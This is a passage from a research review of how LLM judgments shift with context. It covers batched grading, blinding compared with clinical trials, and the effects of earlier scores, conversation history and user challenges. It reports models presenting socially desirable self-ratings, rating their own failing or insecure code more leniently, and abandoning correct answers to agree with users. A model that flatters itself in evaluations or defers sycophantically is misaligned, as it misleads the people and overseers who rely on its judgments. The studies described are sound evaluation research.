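Reordering items can't remove an effect that depends on which items appear together. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example in models that developers have long since replaced. The researchers gave each model a 100-item personality questionnaire, with 1 to 20 items per prompt and a new context for every prompt.

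The models' self-ratings became more favourable as the number of items per prompt increased. When it rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores for the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. On average, the scores changed by 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores. All the models showed this bias, and it was generally stronger in the larger and newer ones.

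Randomizing the item order made little difference, probably because the models recognized the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when the prompt contained only one. The shift therefore did not depend on earlier answers, so masking them would probably not have removed it. Resetting the context after every 20 items did not remove it, since 20 items are enough to reveal the test.

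Researchers still put whole questionnaires into one prompt. Kim and Cho (2026) did this in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, with about 8,000 simulated people per model, and they include order effects and pressure to be consistent among the risks. The simulated people reported watching short videos less often than real Koreans do. This error persisted when Kim and Cho randomized the order for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the fixed order was not the main cause, but the other items in the prompt could still have contributed.

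### Grading items alone and in batches

Xie and Alanwar ran the most thorough test of how other items affect a judgment. They used three tasks, each with 2,000 items: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers and guessing the star ratings of reviews. Five models graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. For each batch, the model read all 25 texts and then wrote 25 grades in one reply, so each grade after the first followed earlier ones.

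As the opening section reported, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harm and science answers. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, the figure was 6–15%. Star ratings were easier, and a new batch moved only 2.9–3.9% of them across the four-star threshold. These changes therefore seem most common where the judgment is hard.

A model's decisions were more stable on items it had graded confidently alone, but for harm and science items they still differed between two batches 6–21% of the time. Smaller batches did not help much. In batches of five, 9–16% of decisions differed from those on the same items graded alone, compared with 12–23% in batches of fifty.

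All this had almost no effect on the usual measure of agreement with human labels, and simple arithmetic explains why. For yes/no decisions, the share that changes between two gradings is:

share changed = errors in the first + errors in the second − 2 × errors in both

Suppose two gradings of the same items each get 30% wrong. If the errors fall on the same items, no decision changes between gradings, but if they fall on different items, 60% of decisions change. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, so an evaluator who validates a batched grader only by its accuracy on labelled data won't see how many decisions change.

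### Order, slot and neighbours

A new random batch changes three things for an item: its slot in the prompt, the other 24 items, and the order in which they appear. Xie and Alanwar separated these with four kinds of change:

| Change to the batch | Order of the others | Slot | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the others | new | same | same |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same |
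| Replace the others | new | same | new |
| Draw a new random batch | new | new | new |

The last row differs from the second only in which items share the prompt, so subtracting one effect from the other isolates the influence of an item's neighbours. Xie and Alanwar did this on an underlying scale, where a model's answer is yes if its score for an item exceeds a threshold. The order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the variation between batches, and the slot for 9–32%. In a larger follow-up experiment that measured it more precisely, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11–22%. The rest came from combinations of slot and neighbours.

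When the other items changed places, only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested. The model grades the first slot before any others, so none of its other grades can influence that decision.

### Why voting leaves many changes

An evaluator might counterbalance every item by grading each batch in several orders and taking the majority decision for each item. The benefit grows slowly as orders are added. With nine orders, which require nine times as much grading, 52–60% of the changes between two random batches remained.

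One reason is that reordering a batch never changes its members, so their influence stays however many votes there are. But even without that influence, Xie and Alanwar estimate that nine votes would leave 42–45% of the changes. The remaining reason is mathematical. If D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the context, and the threshold lies in the middle of the scores, then:

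share of decisions changed = arccos(1 − D) / π

When D is 10%, 14.4% of decisions change, and 4.5% still change when D is 1%. For small D, the share of decisions that change grows with the square root of D, so removing nine tenths of the variation leaves almost a third of the changes. Voting does somewhat worse than averaging the scores, because a vote discards how close each score was to the threshold.

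Drawing new batches for every vote avoids fixed neighbours, but the majority over fifteen random batches still differed from the decision on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. Batching therefore shifts judgments systematically as well as adding random variation. Gemma-4, for instance, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches. Repeating the batches makes the estimate of the batched rate more precise but does not remove this shift.

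Grading items one at a time was sometimes less accurate than taking the majority decision from fifteen batches. When the two methods disagreed, the majority decision matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task. The argument for grading items alone is instead that a student's grade should not depend on which other papers were in the pile.

### Editing the earlier grades and texts

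To find out how the batch affects an item, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a particular grade, changed part of the text and read off the new probabilities. Exchanging the earlier grades or the neighbouring texts for those of another batch had effects of similar size, as described in the opening section. Further edits show that the content of the earlier grades matters:

| Edit | Decisions changed |
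|---|---|
| Lower all earlier grades by one level | 8–54% |
| Shuffle the earlier grades | 5–19% |
| Replace them with the grades the model gives those items alone | 2–12% |
| Replace every neighbouring text with a dash | 12–41% |

The third edit, which restored the grades given in isolation, had the least effect. This may be because grading in a batch distorts the early grades, which then distort the later ones, and the edit removes only that distortion. Another possible explanation is that the model is less affected by early grades that fit the texts.

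Mismatches between grades and texts seem to matter. Exchanging grades and texts together changed 9–22% of decisions. This was less than the sum of the separate effects in all ten combinations, and less than either effect alone in seven. The model was also often less certain when the texts came from one batch and the grades from another. The effects of the model's own answers and of the surrounding information therefore interact, so an estimate of the commitment effect from one masked history may not hold for another.

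### The price of grading items separately

Evaluators batch items because each request repeats the same instructions. Most providers now charge much less for a stretch of text that they have recently processed and stored, which removes most of this saving. Suppose that the rubric and sample answers take up 5,000 tokens and each essay 1,000, and that stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. The cost of the input per essay, in full-price tokens, is:

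- separate requests, nothing stored: 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000
- separate requests, instructions stored: 500 + 1,000 = 1,500
- batches of 25, nothing stored: 200 + 1,000 = 1,200

Separate grading then costs a quarter more than batching instead of five times as much. The shared text must come before the essay, and some models store only texts above a minimum length, which Xie and Alanwar put at 512 to 4,096 tokens. If batching is still necessary, they recommend also grading a sample of items individually and reporting how many decisions differ. This comparison requires no human labels and reveals changes that an accuracy check would miss.

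## What changes when a model cannot see who wrote the work or how it was scored?

Grading each essay in its own context removes the influence of the other essays, but the prompt may still include an earlier grade or reveal that the model wrote the essay. Clinical researchers address a similar problem with the people who rate patients by blinding them, which means withholding information that should not affect a rating. An evaluator can likewise blind a model to who wrote a piece of work, to earlier scores, and to the conversation that produced the work. Experiments from 2026 found clear effects of authorship and earlier scores, but the evidence about the conversation is weaker.

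### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

In many trials, an outcome assessor rates how each patient is doing. An assessor who knows that a patient received the new drug, and expects it to work, may score a borderline symptom as an improvement. *Expected‐value bias in routine third‐trimester growth scans* describes the same bias in physical measurements, where observers adjust their readings toward the value they expect. In the review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026), 44 of 52 trials reported using blinded assessors, who do not know which treatment each patient received.

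To estimate how much blinding matters, researchers divide the odds ratio that unblinded assessors find by the one that blinded assessors find. This ratio of odds ratios is below 1 when the treatment looks better without blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies that made this comparison. Across all outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, so blinding made almost no difference. For subjective yes/no outcomes, it was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found that a drug lowered the odds of a bad outcome by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), unblinded assessors would find an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, a reduction of almost half.

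The 0.64 estimate is imprecise and comes from a single study, but that study compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome within each trial, much as an evaluator compares fresh and in-thread ratings of the same essay. Single studies also found exaggerated effects for subjective ratings on a scale and for the time until an event. The bias may not always favour the new treatment. In trials that compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form, the oral form looked worse to unblinded assessors, although the confidence interval was compatible with no difference.

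Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined more studies and also rated how certain the evidence was:

| Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Different trials (12 studies) | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) | Low |
| Different trials, adjusted for other differences (1 study) | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) | Very low |
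| Within the same trials (3 studies) | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) | Moderate |

Comparisons between different trials are weak evidence because trials without blinding often have other flaws that can exaggerate the effect. Comparisons within a trial avoid this problem and still show a modest bias, but the bias is not universal. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, and 1.01 when the harms were subjective. The case for blinding is therefore strongest where a rater has to use judgment and has a reason to expect a particular result. Grading an essay requires judgment, and seeing an earlier grade gives the rater a result to expect.

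### Raters who do not know the visit number

Psychiatric trials depend heavily on symptom ratings, which can be biased even when raters don't know who received which treatment. Patients usually need a minimum score to enter a trial, so clinic staff under pressure to recruit may rate them as slightly more ill than they are. At later visits, the same staff may expect improvement. Sharp, Kobak and Osman (2011), in *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, describe how some trials have a central group of raters interview patients by video. These raters do not know the visit number, the trial's design or the entry criteria. A different rater usually sees the patient each time, so the new score does not depend on anyone's memory of the old one. In one schizophrenia trial, 18 raters carried out 1,993 interviews with patients at 35 sites.

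Remote raters can also score a recording of an interview that someone else conducted. Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, analysed 3,736 such recordings from five trials. The remote raters did not know which visit or trial site a recording came from, or what score the clinic rater had given. On a 60-point depression scale, the two sets of scores differed by 0.22 points on average, and their intraclass correlation was 0.947. At the screening visit, where patients had to qualify for the trial, the clinic raters' scores were 0.96 points higher.

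The clinic raters also scored the most severely depressed patients higher than the remote raters did, and the mildest patients lower. Random error would produce some of this pattern, because Targum and Catania grouped the patients by the clinic's own scores. An unusually high clinic score is partly due to chance, so a second rater will tend to give a lower one.

This close agreement suggests that knowing the visit number had little effect in these trials. But the clinic raters knew someone might check their recordings, which may have made them more careful. The remote raters also heard only the answers to questions the clinic raters chose to ask. Targum and Catania worked for a company that sells this service, and two of the three people who wrote the videoconferencing review worked for a research institute of another such company.

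### When a model rates its own code

A model has no memory of writing anything, so it can only infer authorship from its context. The prompt can state who wrote the work. The work's position is also a clue, since text in an assistant turn looks like the model's own and text in a user turn looks like something the model received. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested both clues on models from 2024 and 2025.

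In their main test of accuracy, models wrote patches (sets of changes to a program) for real software problems. Automated tests then established which patches worked. The models rated the correctness of each patch on a ten-point scale without seeing the test results, and Khullar and colleagues varied where the patch appeared. For patches that GPT-5 both wrote and rated, the results were:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
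|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new context | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Out of every 100 pairs, the model put about 1 in the wrong order in a new context, about 8 when the patch was in its previous turn, and about 11 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

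The AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Equal leniency toward all patches would not have lowered it, because adding one point to every rating keeps the patches in the same order. An evaluator therefore can't correct the in-thread ratings by subtracting a constant.

Placing a patch in the rater's own previous turn was not enough to produce the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented this way, the AUROC was still 0.99. Across pairs of models, the gap between fresh and in-thread ratings was largest when the same model had written and rated the code. On some other tasks, though, models also gave milder ratings to text that someone else had written and the researchers had placed in the model's turn.

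Stating who wrote the work had little effect. In a separate test, models rated the security risk of code in a new context. The prompt attributed the code to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings across these conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Models rated the same code as much safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues ran this test only on security ratings, so whether a stated author affects ratings of correctness remains open.

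This result may be consistent with the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. The two experiments changed the label in different places, and a label may be too weak to create a bias in a new context but strong enough to reduce one inside a conversation.

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2026), as summarized in *Cross-Context Review*, provides similar evidence. Tsui gave 14 open-weight models identical errors, either in the model's own output or in text from outside. The models often corrected an error from outside but not the same error in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%.

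To blind a model to who wrote a piece of work, the evaluator has to move the work into a new context and present it in a user's message. Deleting the author's name from the prompt is not enough, and giving the model more time to reason is not a reliable substitute. When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated code, the bias did not consistently shrink.

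Developers can easily miss the problem because they often test a rating system on a fixed collection of work by other authors. In such a test, Sonnet's in-thread ratings of GPT-5's patches would have had an AUROC of 0.99. A system that rated its own patches could do much worse. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch in-thread as in a new context. If a developer must keep the rating in the original conversation, the test should use work that the model has just written there.

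The conversations in these experiments were short, and an AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judgment about code that the model has not run. The effects may be larger or smaller in long sessions or on tasks where even fresh ratings are poor.

### A visible earlier score

Raters often get work back with a record of its previous evaluation. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues mentioned in the opening section, a random low score made most models rate a text lower. They compared three prompts. The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third also included the attempt number and an earlier score.

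Ratings ran from 0 to 5, and a text needed 4 to pass. The earlier score was always a random number below 4, so it implied that someone had rejected the text. The 20 texts themselves were of moderate to good quality and never changed. The next table compares the prompt containing the earlier score with the prompt containing no note:

| Model | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in share of texts passed |
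|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

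Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the effect was largest for Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Among the Llama models, the smallest had by far the largest effect and the other two had almost none, so the effect did not vary regularly with size. Code reviews were less affected than summaries, creative writing or factual answers. The effect on passing also depended on how many of a model's scores were near the threshold, which is why Gemma lost more passes than DeepSeek despite a smaller change in score.

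These differences cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the prompt that included it was also the only one that gave the attempt number. The experiment also had no high earlier scores. The models may have moved toward the number they saw, as people's estimates move toward an arbitrary figure (an effect called anchoring). Or they may have treated the text as a rejected draft, whatever the number was.

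Follow-up tests on GPT-4.1 support both explanations. For one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The first digit of the new score was almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested two changes to the prompt on that summary. With neither change, the earlier score and attempt number lowered the rating by 0.43 points. With an instruction to disregard them, the drop was 0.46. The instruction did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the new one, so GPT-4.1 may have ignored the number but still treated the text as a rejected draft. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63.

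Another experiment used a task with right and wrong answers. People had sorted 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules into three categories. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 items, the researchers made up a wrong label, and seeing it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With a warning to disregard the label, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was shown, so the warning apparently worked on this task although it had failed on the summary.

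Every label GPT-4.1 saw in this experiment was wrong. In practice, some earlier labels are right, and Llama 3 8B had been right about half the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether seeing Llama 3 8B's real labels would have made GPT-4.1 more or less accurate overall. Earlier scores can also help human raters whose own judgments are noisy.

The better reason to hide earlier scores is to keep the ratings independent. If a second rater sees the first score, agreement between the two raters is weak evidence that the score is reliable, as it is when a model repeats a grade from earlier in the conversation. An evaluator who thinks the first score is informative can still average the two scores afterwards. Hiding the record is not quite enough if the model produces several scores in one reply, because it can still see the sub-scores and verdicts on neighbouring items that it has already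 written.

### The conversation that produced the work

When a programmer asks a model to check code it wrote earlier in the same session, the context contains the original request, abandoned attempts and reasons for each decision, as well as clues about who wrote the code. This extra information could help the model understand the code, or lead it to treat a mistake as intentional.

The opening section gave two results from *Cross-Context Review*, which tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 found 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of its own work. The full experiment compared four kinds of review by their F1 score, which counts both missed errors and false findings against the reviewer:

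| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The request and the finished work | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh review was significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a fresh review with the request (p = 0.057). These results revise the paper's first version, which reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives but tested only the first of three runs. The fresh review's F1 was 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the others.

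The revision dropped one of the single same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the reviewing model may not have produced them. With the run included, all three comparisons would be significant. Excluding it seems right, but the effect of doing so shows how little data the broader claim depended on.

Language, rather than the missing conversation, may explain even the advantage of new-session reviews over a second same-session review. Reviewers in the original session wrote in Korean, while those in new sessions wrote in English, and models may review better in English. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

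Giving a fresh reviewer the original request did not improve the results, so there is no sign that lacking it was a handicap here. This may be because a reader could find most of the planted errors from the work alone. The request would matter more if the work had no mistakes but did something other than what the user asked for.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether further reviews in new sessions would help. The paper treats the benefit of a fresh review as established, citing the original F1 scores of 28.6% against 24.6% (p = 0.008), which the later revision no longer supports. Its own experiment does not depend on those figures. It used the same 30 pieces of work, but almost all the reviews were written in Korean and an improved program matched the findings, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

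A single fresh review had an F1 of 37.6%. Adding the findings of a second, independent fresh review lowered it to 26.3%. The second review found some new errors but added many more false findings. Part of the drop also came from the scoring, which counted a correct finding against the reviewer if the other review had already reported it. Without these duplicates, F1 recalculated from the averages is about 41% for one review and 35% for two, so more than half of the difference remains.

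Hiding information did not always help in this experiment. When the second reviewer saw questions about the work and an author's answers, F1 was 30.3%, higher than with an independent second review. But in a pilot, the same kind of exchange distracted reviewers. In one case, three of four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers rather than the work. Song told later reviewers to use the answers only for reference, which reduced false findings slightly.

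A better use of several fresh reviews is to keep only the findings they agree on. Accepting an error only if at least two of three independent reviews reported it gave an F1 of 39.3%. This is not much better than the 37.6% for a single review, and it takes three reviews instead of one.

### What the text still reveals

Blinding can fail even if nobody discloses the hidden information. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which independent assessors did not know which patients had received the drug. But 49 of 52 patients in the MDMA group believed they had received it, and 33 of 44 in the placebo group believed they had not. Assessors rely largely on what patients report when rating symptoms, so the patients' expectations could still have influenced the scores.

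Writing style can similarly reveal a text's author. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that GPT-4 can recognize its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text usually is. Moving the text to a new context does not change its style, so a fresh rating can still contain this bias.

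Comparing fresh and in-thread ratings will not reveal a bonus for the text's style, because the text is the same in both and any such bonus largely cancels out. The AUROC of 0.99 for fresh ratings does not rule out a bonus either, because GPT-5 had written all of the patches, and an equal bonus for every patch would not have changed their order.

To detect a model's preference for its own answers, an evaluator needs work by several authors and an outside standard, such as automated tests or human labels. The standard is necessary because the model may have written better answers. Using a different model as the rater helps, but it should come from another family, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models favour the output of related models.

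Blinding also cannot help a model find errors it is unable to recognize. In Song's follow-up experiment, one fresh review found 53% of the planted errors, and a second review, also blinded, raised the total to only 62%.

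## If the fresh answer differs, what else could explain the difference?

Suppose the teacher collects twenty grades from copies of the original conversation and twenty from new conversations, and gets mostly B+ in the first set and mostly A− in the second. Sampling noise can't easily explain the difference, but the model's earlier B+ is only one possible cause. The reset may also have removed facts about the essay, the teacher's insistence, or a wording that made sense only in the original conversation. Researchers have estimated how much some of these factors matter by removing one part of a conversation at a time.

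### Missing information

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real chatbot conversations, each five to ten rounds long. They had four models answer the users' messages again with parts of the history removed. The models were GPT-5.2 and three open-weight models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. GPT-5 compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history, and judged which was better and which stayed on topic.

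| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with the replies masked | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "comparable" was lenient. A shortened history passed if it won significantly more often than the full history, or if the confidence intervals for the two win rates overlapped or were within 10 percentage points of each other. Deleting the whole history still failed for every model. A full reset therefore removes the model's earlier answers but often also changes what the user is asking.

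How much the answer changes depends on the user's message. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new, self-contained requests, 30.5% as requests for a specific change, such as using Python instead of Java, and 33.1% as messages that referred back without specific feedback, such as "Reflect on your response." On the self-contained requests, the two models that Huang and colleagues checked did about equally well with and without the earlier replies.

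The masked histories led to worse answers than the summaries did, but the replies in these conversations came from older chatbots, not the models being tested. When each model continued from its own replies, two of the open-weight models gave better answers with those replies masked. GPT-5.2 and the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, still gave better answers with the full history. So a model's own replies often add little, but an evaluator can't assume that masking them is harmless.

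The 44.7% figure in the opening section comes from a similar comparison in *Beyond the Final Prompt* (August 2026). GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message of 180 conversations with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of at most 160 words. The model wrote the summary before it saw the last message, so it could not pick out only the facts needed to answer it. GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for instance by recommending a different product. Differences in tone or detail did not count.

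| What the model saw besides the last message | Materially different from the full-history answer (95% interval) | Average satisfaction score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | – | 3.80 |
| Summary | 30.8% (20.2–42.1%) | 3.78 |
| Nothing | 44.7% (33.8–56.1%) | 3.31 |

The summary restored almost all of the lost quality, yet nearly a third of the answers still differed. Some of those differences are presumably sampling noise. The model answered only once in each condition, so we don't know how often two answers with the full conversation would have differed. The same noise is part of the 44.7%. The fall in satisfaction is better evidence that the missing turns mattered, because noise alone should not make answers worse on average.

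The author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, works for Aiso, which appears to sell measurements of AI answers. The paper discusses what its results mean for companies that track which brands those answers mention. Half of the conversations came from a commercial collection that other researchers can't obtain. In that half, 68.5% of answers changed when the model received only the last message, compared with 35.4% in the public half.

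### Errors that earlier replies pass on

Earlier replies can also contain information that makes the new answer worse. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. With its UMAP code still in the context, the model copied a setting that was wrong for t-SNE and introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

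Huang and colleagues call it context pollution when errors, invented facts or habits of style in earlier replies spread to later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind (39 cases), GPT-5.2 followed an assumption or task from an earlier reply and missed part of the new instruction. It reused unsuitable code in 30 cases and repeated a false fact in 27.

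To check whether context length caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 errors of these three kinds disappeared. This is only limited evidence that length wasn't the cause, because the unrelated text contained no UMAP setting to copy, so the same error could hardly have recurred. Some errors would probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

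Context pollution is a commitment effect in the broad sense, since it comes from text in the model's own turns. It differs from standing by a grade because a model can copy an old setting into new code without defending an earlier judgment. If a fresh answer is better than an in-thread one, an evaluator should look for a specific mistake in the earlier replies before concluding that the model was sticking to an earlier judgment.

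### Debate and reading

A conversation can also change a model's answer through argument. Geng and colleagues had models answer a set of questions, take part in a long activity, and answer the questions again. In one activity, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and requests that one would fulfil and the other would refuse. In a one-sided version, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, for example by presenting facts. In another activity, models read political books and other texts, cut off at 80,000 words, and then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. In a research activity, the models searched the web for material themselves.

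| Model | Debate | One-sided persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The table shows the share of stated positions that changed. Some of each figure could be noise, because the main results have no baseline in which a model answered twice with nothing in between. For the political questions, the research column gives a rough upper limit on that noise, since random changes would show up there too. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers changed after research, so most of the 13.5% that changed after reading is probably a real effect. By the same reasoning, at most about 10.8% of Grok 4's answers changed at random,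 well below the 27.2% that changed after reading. The debates used different questions, so they have no comparable limit.

Reading is the simpler case, because nobody argues with the model and it has no position to defend. Its answers still moved toward the political side of the text. To test whether specific information caused the shift, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. With conservative texts chosen for this test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90.0% of cases when it read the full texts, and in 83.3–90.0% when 10 to 200 of the most relevant sentences were masked. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts.

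The reverse test makes that less certain. Grok 4 changed its position in 76.7% of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90.0% again when it read fifty, so a small part of the text was almost enough. Masking 200 sentences also leaves most of a long book in place, since an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences. Each percentage seems to be based on only about 30 cases.

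A change after a debate is harder to interpret because the context also contains the model's own arguments. An evaluator could separate their effect from that of the opponent's arguments by masking one side's turns, or by giving the model the opponent's arguments in a document without the rest of the exchange.

### What "Are you sure?" measures

Many researchers have tested how firmly models hold their answers by challenging them. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, an early example, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked the ChatGPT of the time "Are you sure?" whenever it answered correctly. On a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 22.0%. Accuracy could only fall in this test, because the researchers never challenged a wrong answer.

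Sampling noise explains some of the loss. Suppose the model ignored the challenge and just answered afresh, and let p be its probability of answering a given question correctly. The share of correct answers that it would lose is:

1 − (average of p²) / (average of p)

This can't exceed 1 minus the average of p, because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At 66.7% accuracy, fresh answers would therefore replace at most a third of the correct answers with wrong ones. ChatGPT lost two thirds of them, so the challenge itself must have had an effect.

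Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, extended the method to eight kinds of challenge, including rudeness, a claim of expertise and a false agreement ("I completely agree, the answer is clearly…", followed by a wrong option). They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over several rounds, again challenging only correct answers. Their consistency score gives each round less than half the weight of the previous one, so a model that is wrong only in the first round scores lower than one that is right only in the first round.

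In these tests, the model's visible answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, and the user's doubt makes it less likely to. The tests measure the net effect. If a model never changes its answer, it may have a strong commitment effect, or doubt may not affect it. A commitment effect may also be present in a model that changes often, if the challenge outweighs it, as happened with GPT-4o when Kumaran and colleagues gave it opposing advice.

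The wording of the challenge adds a further complication, because some challenges name another answer and others don't. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation with different messages:

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
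|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, without an objection | 77 | 1 |
| The right answer, without an objection | 10 | 57 |

When the user named the right answer, the model accepted it for 70% of the questions it had got wrong. When the user named a wrong answer, the model lost 65% of its right ones. It seems to have adopted whatever answer the user named, mostly regardless of whether it was true. The bare objection mostly did harm, since the model lost 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. The ten right answers lost in the last row are probably scoring errors. Seven other models also corrected far more errors when the user named the right answer than when they were asked to try again.

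After the model had kept its wrong answers to 81 questions, Tran asked the questions again in a new chat, and the model got all 81 wrong. The result could hardly have been different, because the new chat repeated the prompt that had produced the first wrong answer and the model always chose the most probable token. It is therefore only weak evidence that commitment didn't cause the model to keep its wrong answers.

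A model might accept a named answer for reasons other than deference to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes attributing the same false claim to either the user or another source, and varying whether the user will see the reply. If a model follows other sources as readily as it follows the user, at least part of what researchers call sycophancy is a general tendency to believe the context.

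### Objections before and after the answer

An objection raised before a model answers can differ from a later one in content as well as timing. Raising it early is meant to remove commitment, because the model has no earlier answer to defend. SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, compared early and late objections and reported that models give in more often to early ones. But in the two mildest versions of its objections, only the early ones named an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) added a late objection that also named an answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and task.

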